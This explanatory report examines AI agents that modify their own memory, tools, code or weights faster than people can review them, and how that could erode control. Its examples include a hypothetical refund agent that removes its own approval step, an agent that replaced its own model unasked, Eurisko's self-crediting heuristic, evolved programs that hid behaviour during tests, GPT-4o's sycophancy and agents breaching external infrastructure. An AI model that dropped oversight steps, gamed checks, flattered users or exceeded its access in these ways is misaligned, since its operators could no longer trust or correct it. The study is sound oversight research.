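# Rapid self-directed mutation in AI systems: loss of control and the expectation of stable behaviour

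## What does it mean for an AI system to change itself after release?

Developers usually test an AI system once, release it, and expect it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. Rapid self-directed mutation is a descriptive name for a scenario in which that expectation fails because the system chooses and makes changes to itself faster than people can check them. It may change its instructions, memory, code or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output). Researchers mostly use the terms self-modification or self-evolution. The worry is that the test results no longer apply to the changed system, and that the people responsible for it find this out late or cannot undo the changes.

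Suppose a company uses an agent, meaning an AI model with software around it that lets it act over many steps, to answer customers and issue refunds. On Monday the agent passes its tests, including one that checks that it asks a person to approve any large refund. On Tuesday it saves a note to its memory that customers complain about waiting for approval. On Wednesday it merges that note with several others into a general rule about avoiding unnecessary steps. On Thursday, while fixing a slow script, it rewrites the tool that sends refunds, and the new code has no approval step. By Friday it is paying large refunds without asking anyone. Nobody attacked the agent, and each edit looked like routine maintenance. The underlying model is the same as before, and the company's dashboard still shows Monday's version number.

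The case is invented, but working systems already have these abilities. *SelfMem* (2026) describes an agent with tools for writing, merging, replacing and deleting its own memories, and for defining new memory tools when the supplied ones are inadequate. The agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) can modify its entire code repository, including its instructions, its tools and the code that organises its work on a task. The order of the edits also matters. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent as a frozen language model plus changeable text and code, so that every update changes the agent that writes the next one. In the invented case, the agent that made Thursday's edit already had Wednesday's rule in its memory, and the company never tested that agent.

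### The parts of a system

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. People rarely use a model alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The scaffold is the software around a model (prompts, memory, tools, control code) that makes it an agent.

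Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this in a compact form. They write an agent at a given time as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and they break the scaffold down further:

Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here p is the prompts and standing instructions, m is the memory together with the rules for storing and retrieving it, T is the set of tools the agent can call, and g is the remaining control logic. The agent's behaviour depends on both θ and Σ, so it can change even when the weights are frozen. The refund agent changed m and then T, while θ stayed the same. Ren and colleagues also place safety constraints in the scaffold, under g, so an agent with permission to edit its whole scaffold is also permitted to edit some of the limits on itself.

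The scaffold of many agents includes a self-description file, a text loaded into every session that tells the agent who it is and how to behave. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that may have access to its user's messages, files and calendar, inserts several such files into the model's context, including SOUL.md for voice and stance and AGENTS.md for operating rules. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent that it starts each session fresh, that its files are its memory, and that it should read and update them. "This file is yours to evolve", the template adds. It also tells the agent to inform the user of any change to the file. This precaution is sensible but weak, because the agent is free to edit the file that contains the instruction.

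Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, with effects across many tasks, and scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. Rewriting a text file in the scaffold takes a second, and so does restoring it if somebody kept the old version.

### From training to release

The usual development process leaves little room for an AI system to change itself. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a base model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. They then alternate between fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, and testing it until the results meet their specifications. Then they add the scaffold, release the system, monitor its performance, and issue updates. Eventually a new version replaces the old one. The weights do not change between updates.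 Fan, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, "A language model is trained once and frozen", but they also report an exception, a model that edited its own weights.

Because of that freeze, people expect behavioural stability, meaning that a released system will keep behaving, within known limits, as it did when its developers tested it. If an agent handles 1,000 independent test cases without a failure, its failure rate on such cases is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the system and the kinds of case it meets stay the same. The company's thousand passes are evidence about the refund tool as it was before Thursday's edit.

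*READY or Not* (2026), which deals with agents in business use, treats fitness for deployment as a claim about one version lineage in one context, not a permanent property of the agent. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), when a developer updates the model, revises a prompt or changes the retrieval index (the catalogue a system uses to look things up), any evidence that depended on the changed part has to be reassessed, and results for an earlier model do not carry over by default. The same paper adds that developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the parts that stayed the same. But they can do this only if they know which parts those are, and a developer who wrote the update is much more likely to know than one whose agent wrote it.

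Certification bodies face a milder form of this difficulty with ordinary software, where the vendor at least decides what goes into each build. *SoK* (2026) examines the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which a certificate applies to a named version. When a vendor ships new builds every week or every day, an evaluation that takes months certifies a build that is long out of date. Evaluators could instead certify the process that produces the builds, or a small stable core, but neither option is workable yet.

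*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployment in which an agent's performance changed outside the recorded production releases. This is evidence against assuming that a system has not changed because it has had no new release. However, it is a single deployment, and many things besides self-modification can shift an agent's scores.

### Three things that are not self-modification

In this report, self-modification means an AI system changing its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights in a way that affects its later behaviour. People often confuse it with other kinds of variation and change.

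People most often confuse self-modification with ordinary variation in an unchanged model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a poor one minutes later. An agent also adapts within a task as its conversation grows and its plans change. Ren and colleagues count all of this as temporary state, which a system typically discards when the task ends, and reserve "self-improvement" for updates that the system saves to its weights or scaffold. To tell a real change from chance, testers have to compare versions under matched conditions. Fan and colleagues gave the edited and unedited versions of their model the same problems with the same random seeds (the starting values that fix a computer's random choices), then compared the answers pair by pair.

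*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines self-change in much the same way. An agent changes itself when it retains an update to its own memory, tools, architecture or weights and uses it again. A program that revises its own draft answer changes only its output, and AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, changes only the programs it is working on. Even a retained update may have no effect, because a stored memory can repeat information the agent would have had anyway. A long edit log is therefore poor evidence of large change, and editing one line of a tool can matter more than adding a hundred notes to memory.

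An update by the developer differs from a change the system makes to itself because the developer chose it. Developers fine-tune released models and connect them to new databases, and such an update may alter behaviour far more than anything an agent does to itself in a week. But a developer who ships an update knows that there is something to retest, even if the retesting is careless.

An AI that changes itself after release is most easily confused with one that helps to build its successor. Most public discussion of "recursive self-improvement" concerns the second case. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares it to a family in which people ask a current AI to create a better one, its child, then ask the child to create its own child, and so on. After a few generations, the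 descendants might differ a good deal from the first AI. But the first AI keeps running unchanged, and its successor is a separate system that people can test before they use it. Zittrain also mentions the possibility of systems that could change their own weights in response to what they hear from other systems. In that case there is no separate successor to test, and he doubts that tests of a single model before release could easily catch the result.

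If a new model replaces the old one without any testing first, users face much the same problem as if the old one had edited itself.

### What "self-directed" and "rapid" mean

A change is self-directed when the system decides what the change will be, whether or not anyone asked for an improvement. For example, an operator might tell an agent to make itself better at its job, but the agent still decides what to alter. The change would not be self-directed if the operator dictated the new text word for word and the agent only saved it.

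AI systems can also change themselves without being asked to. In experiments that the security company Irregular published in September 2026, a coding agent assigned routine maintenance fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered both the application it maintained and future instances of the agent itself. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything, according to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. Calling such a change "self-directed" means only that its content came from the system, and implies nothing about wishes or awareness.

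Some arrangements fall between a developer update and self-directed change. Ren and colleagues distinguish agents that edit their own files directly from agents whose recorded experience feeds a separate training procedure. In the second arrangement, a developer wrote the training rule, but the agent's conduct supplied the material. If people select that material, the result is close to a developer update. If it is added every night without anyone reading it, the developer has chosen the method but left the content to the system, and it seems fair to call the change self-directed.

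"Rapid" here means fast relative to review. Suppose an agent makes twenty edits a day and its reviewer can properly read eight. After five working days, sixty edits are in use that no person has read. An agent that edits itself once a month is also rapid if its owners look only once a year. A thousand edits an hour would not be rapid if each had to pass a check, called a gate, before taking effect.

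Nominal review does not help much. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. He proposes judging oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. For the refund agent, that period starts with the rewritten tool on Thursday and may last until an accountant asks about the payments.

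### Loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the United States, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The definition also includes the inability to return the system to an earlier safe state. One of the paper's seven indicators of the risk is drift, the gradual loss of a system's safe behaviour during use. The paper links drift to systems that modify their own architecture or training.

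Sources disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and covers both people who passively cede control and systems that actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues similarly require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the United States in September 2025 uses a broader definition, which includes any system that alters its safety constraints without authorisation.

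In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control and instead proposed three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

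How one reads the evidence depends on the definition one chooses. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, although they had found documented cases of all their warning signs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommends continuing to monitor the components that could enable them. Small deviations could be common even if the catastrophic cases are doubtful.

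The refund agent would probably meet the Senate bill's definition, since it removed a safety constraint without authorisation. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this is a deviation. By the institute's definition, the company has not lost control, because it can still switch the agent off and restore Monday's version, assuming someone kept a copy and someone notices the change.

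## How could rapid self-change lead to loss of control?

The company with the refund agent had a good test result on Monday, and by Friday the result was nearly worthless. The argument that this kind of thing could end in loss of control has five premises:

1. The tests describe the version that the testers ran, version n.
2. The system itself then makes version n+1, and goes on making new versions.
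3. The changes arrive faster than people review them.
4. Some of the unreviewed changes alter behaviour that matters for safety.
5. Some of those changes do serious harm, or leave people unable to restore a safe version, before anyone notices.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the tests are out of date, and premise 3 is that nobody knows by how much. The conclusion that the system is less safe than its test results suggest also requires premise 4. Only premise 5 is about losing control. Even with premise 5, the argument falls well short of showing that a catastrophe would follow, since an agent can do serious harm to one company's accounts without threatening anybody else.

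### Tests of an older version

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it can be overstated, because evidence about the unchanged parts of a system still holds. A refund agent that saves a note about one customer's preferred language is, for nearly every purpose, the same agent that passed its tests on Monday. Testers could also let an agent modify itself for a month before release, which would give them evidence about how it changes, though only under the kind of experience it had that month.

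A system can make version n+1 only if it has permission to write to its memory, tools or weights, and an operator who dislikes the risk can withhold that permission. So premise 2 is true only of some systems, and usually someone chose to give those systems the access.

### Machine speed and human review

The worry about pace is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) conceded that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but argued that this may happen long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is no use. People control machines by feedback, which means that they see what is happening and then respond. If a machine handles its data faster than people can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer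 than its owner. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener also discussed machines that changed themselves. The checkers programs of the time could stop playing, review the records of past games, and change how heavily they weighted the features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they had escaped the completely effective control of their makers, which is a strong conclusion to draw from losing at checkers. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known of these programs, disagreed in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he argued that a machine has no will and that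 "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer specified. Samuel may well have been right about where a machine's aims come from, but a programmer can still write a rule without foreseeing its results, which is all that Wiener's argument requires.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave another reason to expect the gap to widen. He thought that once people had built a machine of superhuman intelligence, such machines would design all later ones. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is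 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If Good was right, reviewers would face changes that were harder to understand as well as more numerous. However, he was writing about machines that design their successors. Wiener's argument is enough for the scenario here, because it applies to an agent of ordinary ability that edits its own files quickly.

Some arithmetic shows how fast reviewers can fall behind. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, each of which takes effect at once, and its reviewers can read 50. The backlog grows by 150 a day, so after ten days 1,500 changes are in use that nobody has read. If the reviewers take the changes in order, they will need another 30 days to reach the newest one, because 1,500 / 50 = 30. More generally, if an agent makes a changes a day and people review r of them, the newest change after t days has to wait

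(a/r − 1) × t days.

If an agent makes 200 changes to itself a day and people review 50 of them in order, each day of operation adds three days to the wait for review. A change made on day 10 is reviewed on day 40, when the agent will have made 8,000 changes and people will have read 2,000 of them.

Sensible reviewers would read the riskiest changes first. If only ten of each day's 200 changes affect payments or permissions, reviewers can read all ten the same day and spend their other 40 reviews on a random sample of the rest. But somebody has to sort the changes first, and they could misjudge a change like the edit that removed the refund agent's approval step, which looked like a repair to a slow script. The company could also hire four times as many reviewers, which would work until the agent sped up or the company bought more agents.

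Real organisations may not let a queue grow like this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Their total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

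The company coped mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Careful review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that got a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge, a figure that peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful review. For anyone overseeing a self-modifying agent, this is more worrying than the growing backlog, because if reviewers approve changes without really reading them, no backlog appears in the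 records.

He and colleagues also report evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let through a flood of bad code. Bug fixes were also no more overrepresented than new features among the pull requests that followed AI-labelled ones. Their interpretation seems right, but the results are weaker evidence about slow or hidden damage, because developers can revert or fix only the defects they notice. A missing approval step, for example, doesn't crash anything, so it might sit in the code for weeks.

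The AI tools in this study were mostly changing the company's products, and people decided what to ask for, so the study is not about self-modification. It supports premise 3 well, though only at one company, and gives almost no support to premise 4.

### Small risks and many changes

An agent need not be malicious, or even unusually careless, for some of its changes to affect safety. A small risk per change is enough if there are many changes. If each change has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n changes is harmful is

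1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and n at 100, the chance of at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An agent that makes 200 changes a day makes 100 in half a day. The 1,500 unread changes in the backlog example would include about 15 harmful ones on average, and the chance that none are harmful is about one in 3.5 million.

These results depend heavily on p, and the 1% is invented. If only one change in ten thousand is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change among the 1,500 drops to 14%. "Harmful" here covers anything from a slightly misleading reply to a missing safeguard, so a 63% chance of at least one harmful change is very different from a 63% chance of catastrophe.

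Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because each change becomes part of the agent that writes the next one. Without independence, the chance of at least one harmful change in 100 could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, even if each change has exactly a 1% chance of being harmful.

The chance of at least one harmful change in 100 can be as low as 1%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent adopts a bad rule first thing in the morning, which makes all of the next 100 changes harmful, and that otherwise none are. The average number of harmful changes is still one, as it was with independent risks. When harm is clustered like this, it is at least easier to catch, because a reviewer who opens any of the 100 changes will find a bad one. The chance rises to 100% if exactly one change in every hundred is harmful, at a random place in the sequence. A reviewer who reads a quarter of the changes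 will then miss it three times out of four.

The risk per change can rise over time if earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. For example, if the risk is 1% for each of the first 50 changes and 2% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one harmful change is 78%, compared with 63% if the risk stays at 1%. The risk could also fall if the agent saves the corrections it receives and acts on them.

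Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes each harmful change is harmful by itself. The refund agent's rule about unnecessary steps and its repair of a slow tool were each reasonable, but together they caused trouble. Among 100 changes there are 4,950 pairs, and a reviewer who approves changes one at a time may not consider any of them. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) uses the term "compositional drift" for updates that are each reasonable but together produce behaviour that nobody authorised. Tallam thinks this is the main way persistent self-modifying agents fail, and that it is more typical of them than a sudden turn to bad behaviour.

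### Drift that overseers cannot see

Tallam also offers formulas for the gap between how much an agent has changed and how much its overseers can see. They divide the agent into five layers: the pretrained model, the later training that shapes its conduct, the self-description, the memory, and any changes to the weights during use. The total drift between times t₀ and t₁ is a weighted sum over the layers:

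D(t₀, t₁) = Σ α_ℓ d_ℓ(z_ℓ(t₀), z_ℓ(t₁)), for ℓ = 1 to 5.

Here z_ℓ(t) is the state of layer ℓ at time t, d_ℓ is some measure of distance suited to that layer, and α_ℓ reflects how much the layer matters for safety. Overseers never see the agent's full state, x(t). They see a partial view of it, O(x(t)), which might consist of some files, logs and recent behaviour. The observable drift is the distance between two such views:

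D_obs(t₀, t₁) = d_O(O(x(t₀)), O(x(t₁))).

On this account, the danger is that actual drift (D) grows much faster than observable drift (D_obs). A manager who looked only at the version number on the dashboard would have seen no drift in the refund agent all week.

These formulas are mainly a way to state the problem exactly. To use them, somebody would have to decide how far apart two memories are, and how to compare that distance with a change in weights. Tallam's score for how hard each layer is to oversee, the governance load, is easier to calculate:

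g_ℓ = μ_ℓ c_ℓ (1 − r_ℓ) / (o_ℓ + ε).

In this formula μ_ℓ is how often the layer changes, c_ℓ how strongly it affects later behaviour, r_ℓ how easily people can reverse a change, and o_ℓ how easily they can observe one. All four run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, set at 0.05, stops the score from blowing up when a layer is almost impossible to observe. With Tallam's inputs, the loads for memory and weights are:

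- Memory: 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.61
- Weights: 0.20 × 1.00 × (1 − 0.10) / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.90

The self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because people can easily read and restore it. Weights change less often than memory but score higher, because changes to them are harder to see and undo.

Tallam calls the inputs heuristic and doesn't claim to have measured them, but the ranking depends on them. If better inspection tools raised the observability of weights from 0.15 to 0.40, their load would drop to 0.40 and memory would become the harder layer to oversee. If the operator kept good daily copies of the memory and this raised its reversibility from 0.35 to 0.90, its load would fall from 0.61 to about 0.09. This suggests that keeping copies is a low-effort way to make oversight easier. But the score doesn't account for the number of reviewers or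 the length of their queue, so a low load doesn't mean that reviewers are keeping up.

### From unnoticed change to lost control

A company can tolerate an agent that is somewhat worse than its tests suggested if it finds the fault while it can still restore an earlier version. Suppose the company keeps daily copies of its agent for 14 days. In the backlog example, a change made on day ten waits 30 days for review. If that change is harmful, all 14 copies will contain it by the time anyone finds out, even if the agent hasn't deleted or hidden anything. The company may have an older copy in an archive, but that copy will lack a month of useful memory, so managers will be tempted to patch the current version instead.

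Restoring only part of an agent may not be enough either. In a small experiment by Tallam, much of the changed behaviour remained after the original self-description was restored, because the agent still had the memory it had built up in the meantime. Restoring the whole agent would not recover the refunds it had already paid.

Safety engineers study a similar problem in aircraft and chemical plants. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their methods to AI. The method treats safety as a controller keeping a system within set limits. The controller can fail even when every part works as intended, for instance because its measurements arrive late. An old test report has much the same effect, since people who rely on it are steering a system that has since changed. Barrett and colleagues say they have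 not yet fully dealt with systems that modify their own training or architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Loss of control can be active, or it can be passive, with people ceding control. Barrett and colleagues, reviewing other work, also distinguish sudden loss from gradual loss. The five premises lead most naturally to loss that is passive and gradual. Reviewers approve changes they haven't understood, and eventually nobody knows exactly what is running, although anyone could still switch it off.

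For rapid self-change to lead to catastrophe, the system would also need to be capable of enormous, irreversible harm, and people would have to be unable to stop it even after they noticed. Self-modification could contribute to both conditions, but it doesn't create either by itself. A refund agent could rewrite itself a million times and still only be able to pay refunds, if it couldn't change the bank's limits on its account. But an agent might change a tool in a way that gives it wider access, or improve itself until its overseers can no longer contain it, as in Good's argument. The same bad change might also reach thousands of copies of an agent at once. Each possibility needs its own evidence, and the fact that tests go out of date is not evidence for any of them.

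Recent incidents support part of premise 5, though they didn't involve self-modification. According to Cybernews, OpenAI agents breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed the relevant training runs. Agents can therefore do real damage before people intervene, but in this case the intervention worked well enough to prevent a permanent loss of control.

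### Automated review and held changes

The main objection to the argument is that it depends on two unnecessary assumptions: that people read every change, and that changes take effect before anyone has read them. Software can check changes about as fast as other software makes them, which removes much of Wiener's worry about the different speeds of people and machines. An operator can also hold each change until it passes a check. The 1,500 changes in the backlog would then be only proposals, and the agent in use would still be an approved version. Fast self-modification therefore doesn't have to outrun review, and whether it does is largely up to the operator.

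Automated checking would still leave some risk, because checkers make mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day, 1% of them are harmful, and a checker catches 95% of the harmful ones. On average, the agent would propose two harmful changes a day, and one would get past the checker every ten days. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in ten days is 63%. Without the checker, the agent would reach the same chance in half a day. The checker makes harmful changes twenty times less frequent, but an agent may run for years, which is long enough for many to get through.

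A checker that uses the same model as the agent may share its blind spots and so pass a whole class of harmful changes every time. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers, as He and colleagues note. A checker that reviews changes one at a time will also miss harmful combinations unless somebody regularly retests the whole agent, which takes longer than reading an edit.

Holding changes for review helps only with the changes the operator holds. A company that checks every edit to its agent's code but lets the agent write freely to its memory would have missed the refund agent's bad rule. The operator must also prevent the agent from editing the check. Later sections cover proposed solutions to these design problems.

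Waiting also puts the agent at a disadvantage. If people do the checking, it gets 50 improvements a day, while a competitor that skips the wait gets 200. The company in the study by He and colleagues had a numerical target for merged pull requests, and human review declined as the numbers rose, although the company never decided to abandon it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without it.

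## What happened when earlier software changed after release?

Software was changing itself long before anyone built an agent on a language model. The checkers programs that worried Wiener did, and later programs rewrote their own rules, evolved in simulation, or altered their own code as they spread. Companies have also updated released systems and seen behaviour they did not expect. These cases are real, unlike the refund agent, and for several of them the developer or a regulator published an account with dates and times.

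### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, and also discover new heuristics. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so a rule that could alter the design of a ship could also alter another rule. Each concept had a Worth score from 0 to 1000 that reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred rules with higher scores.

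Eurisko's best-known success came in a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships. It mutated a starting design, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It was good at finding loopholes in the tournament's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit. Eurisko won in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

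Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had a Worth close to the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. When he monitored it, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth. This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. An operator today has the same problem if an agent can edit the check on its own changes.

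H59 also corrupted Eurisko's record of who or what had created each concept. According to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, every entry named Lenat when the experiments began, and more and more entries later named heuristics. People can use such a record to tell which parts of a system they did not write, but only if the system cannot freely edit it.

In another run, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first to be deleted, which solved the problem. In a different order, Eurisko would have deleted many useful heuristics first.

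Lenat even let Eurisko's rules determine how quickly it handled interruptions. A user's request joined a list of tasks with a high but not unlimited priority, and Eurisko dealt with it quickly only because some of its rules called for courtesy. Lenat reports no harm from this, and he could always turn the machine off, but the same design would be questionable in a program that pays refunds.

Lenat made Eurisko's control code editable so that the program could improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs". Elsewhere in its code, Eurisko repeatedly replaced a function for comparing two items with a faster one that was sometimes wrong. A few of these substitutions helped, but most introduced bugs. The refund agent made a similar mistake when it replaced a slow tool with a quicker one that left something out.

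Eurisko's heuristics originally contained blocks of code about 60 lines long, and changes to these blocks nearly always produced useless rules. Lenat's group gradually split the blocks into pieces of about three lines, each with a known purpose. After that, a high percentage of the changes produced valid rules.

Eurisko could also sometimes learn from a bad edit. It once replaced an "and" with an "or" in the conditions of a successful heuristic. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant more often, but it never turned out to be. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules against similar edits. Two of these rules became permanent, one in altered form. This is modest evidence that the risk per change can fall as a system gains experience.

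Eurisko's changes were self-directed, but they came slowly enough for one person to keep up with them. During the work on fleets, Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. The work took 1,300 hours, so he must have done this about 100 times. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko the other 40%. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, or two an hour, and 11 of them were valuable new heuristics.

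### Programs that evolved

In digital evolution, a computer copies small programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps those that score best on some measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of results they had not intended, some of which exposed bugs in their own code.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved, hoping they would walk or crawl. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is a quick way to move during a short trial. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

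Charles Ofria's case is closer to the problem of testing a system that changes. He was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system ran the mutant alone in a test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This seemed to work at first, but then copying rates in the main population began to rise again. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

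He changed the test inputs to look like those in the main population. Some programs then evolved so that they randomly did or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing a single test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These programs were far too simple to intend to deceive anyone. If a test removes every variant that misbehaves during the test, the survivors will include any that misbehave only at other times. The same could happen to an agent that proposes many changes to itself and keeps those that pass a fixed set of checks. The stories are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the contributors chose them for being surprising rather than typical.

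### Viruses that altered their form

Around 1990, virus writers began to produce polymorphic viruses, which changed their own code each time they copied themselves. Antivirus programs at the time relied heavily on signatures, sequences of bytes found in every copy of a known virus. Every copy of a polymorphic virus did the same thing, but the code differed, so a signature from one copy might not match the next. The virus's writer decided how the code could vary, and the virus selected among the variations, often at random. It could do this in a fraction of a second on each new machine, with nobody reviewing the result.

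The changes to these viruses' code were not supposed to affect behaviour, so they are not strictly self-modification as defined here. Because a virus had to behave in much the same way however its code varied, defenders began to run suspicious programs in a simulated computer and watch what they did. They kept using signatures, which are quick and need little computation, for the many threats that did not change.

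Anyone who oversees a self-modifying agent has to choose between the same two methods, comparing files and watching behaviour. Comparing files shows that something has changed, but not reliably how much the change matters. The code of a polymorphic virus could change almost completely while its behaviour stayed the same, whereas the refund agent lost its approval step in what looked like a minor repair. Watching behaviour is closer to what people care about, but it is slower, can raise false alarms about harmless programs, and covers only what the system does while somebody is watching. Ofria's programs would have passed such an inspection if he had watched them only in his test environment.

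Undoing the damage was harder than detecting it. A user could clean one computer or restore it from a backup made before the infection, but the copies on other people's machines remained.

### Chatbots in public use

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had added filters, run extensive user studies and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. In Tay's first 24 hours online, a group of users exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and Tay posted offensive words and images. Tay first repeated what users said, then generated offensive conversations itself, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply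 Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. By 25 March, Microsoft had taken Tay offline and apologised.

Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability in its apology, so it is unclear how much Tay itself had changed. Tay may have only repeated what people told it to say, in which case it was the same system that had passed the tests, facing users the testers had not anticipated. It may also have learned from those messages, which would mean that hostile users had in effect updated it. Microsoft had some reason for optimism because about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, but they were a different public from Tay's. Microsoft switched Tay off easily, but said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

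In the next two cases, people chose the changes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

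The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and user-test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

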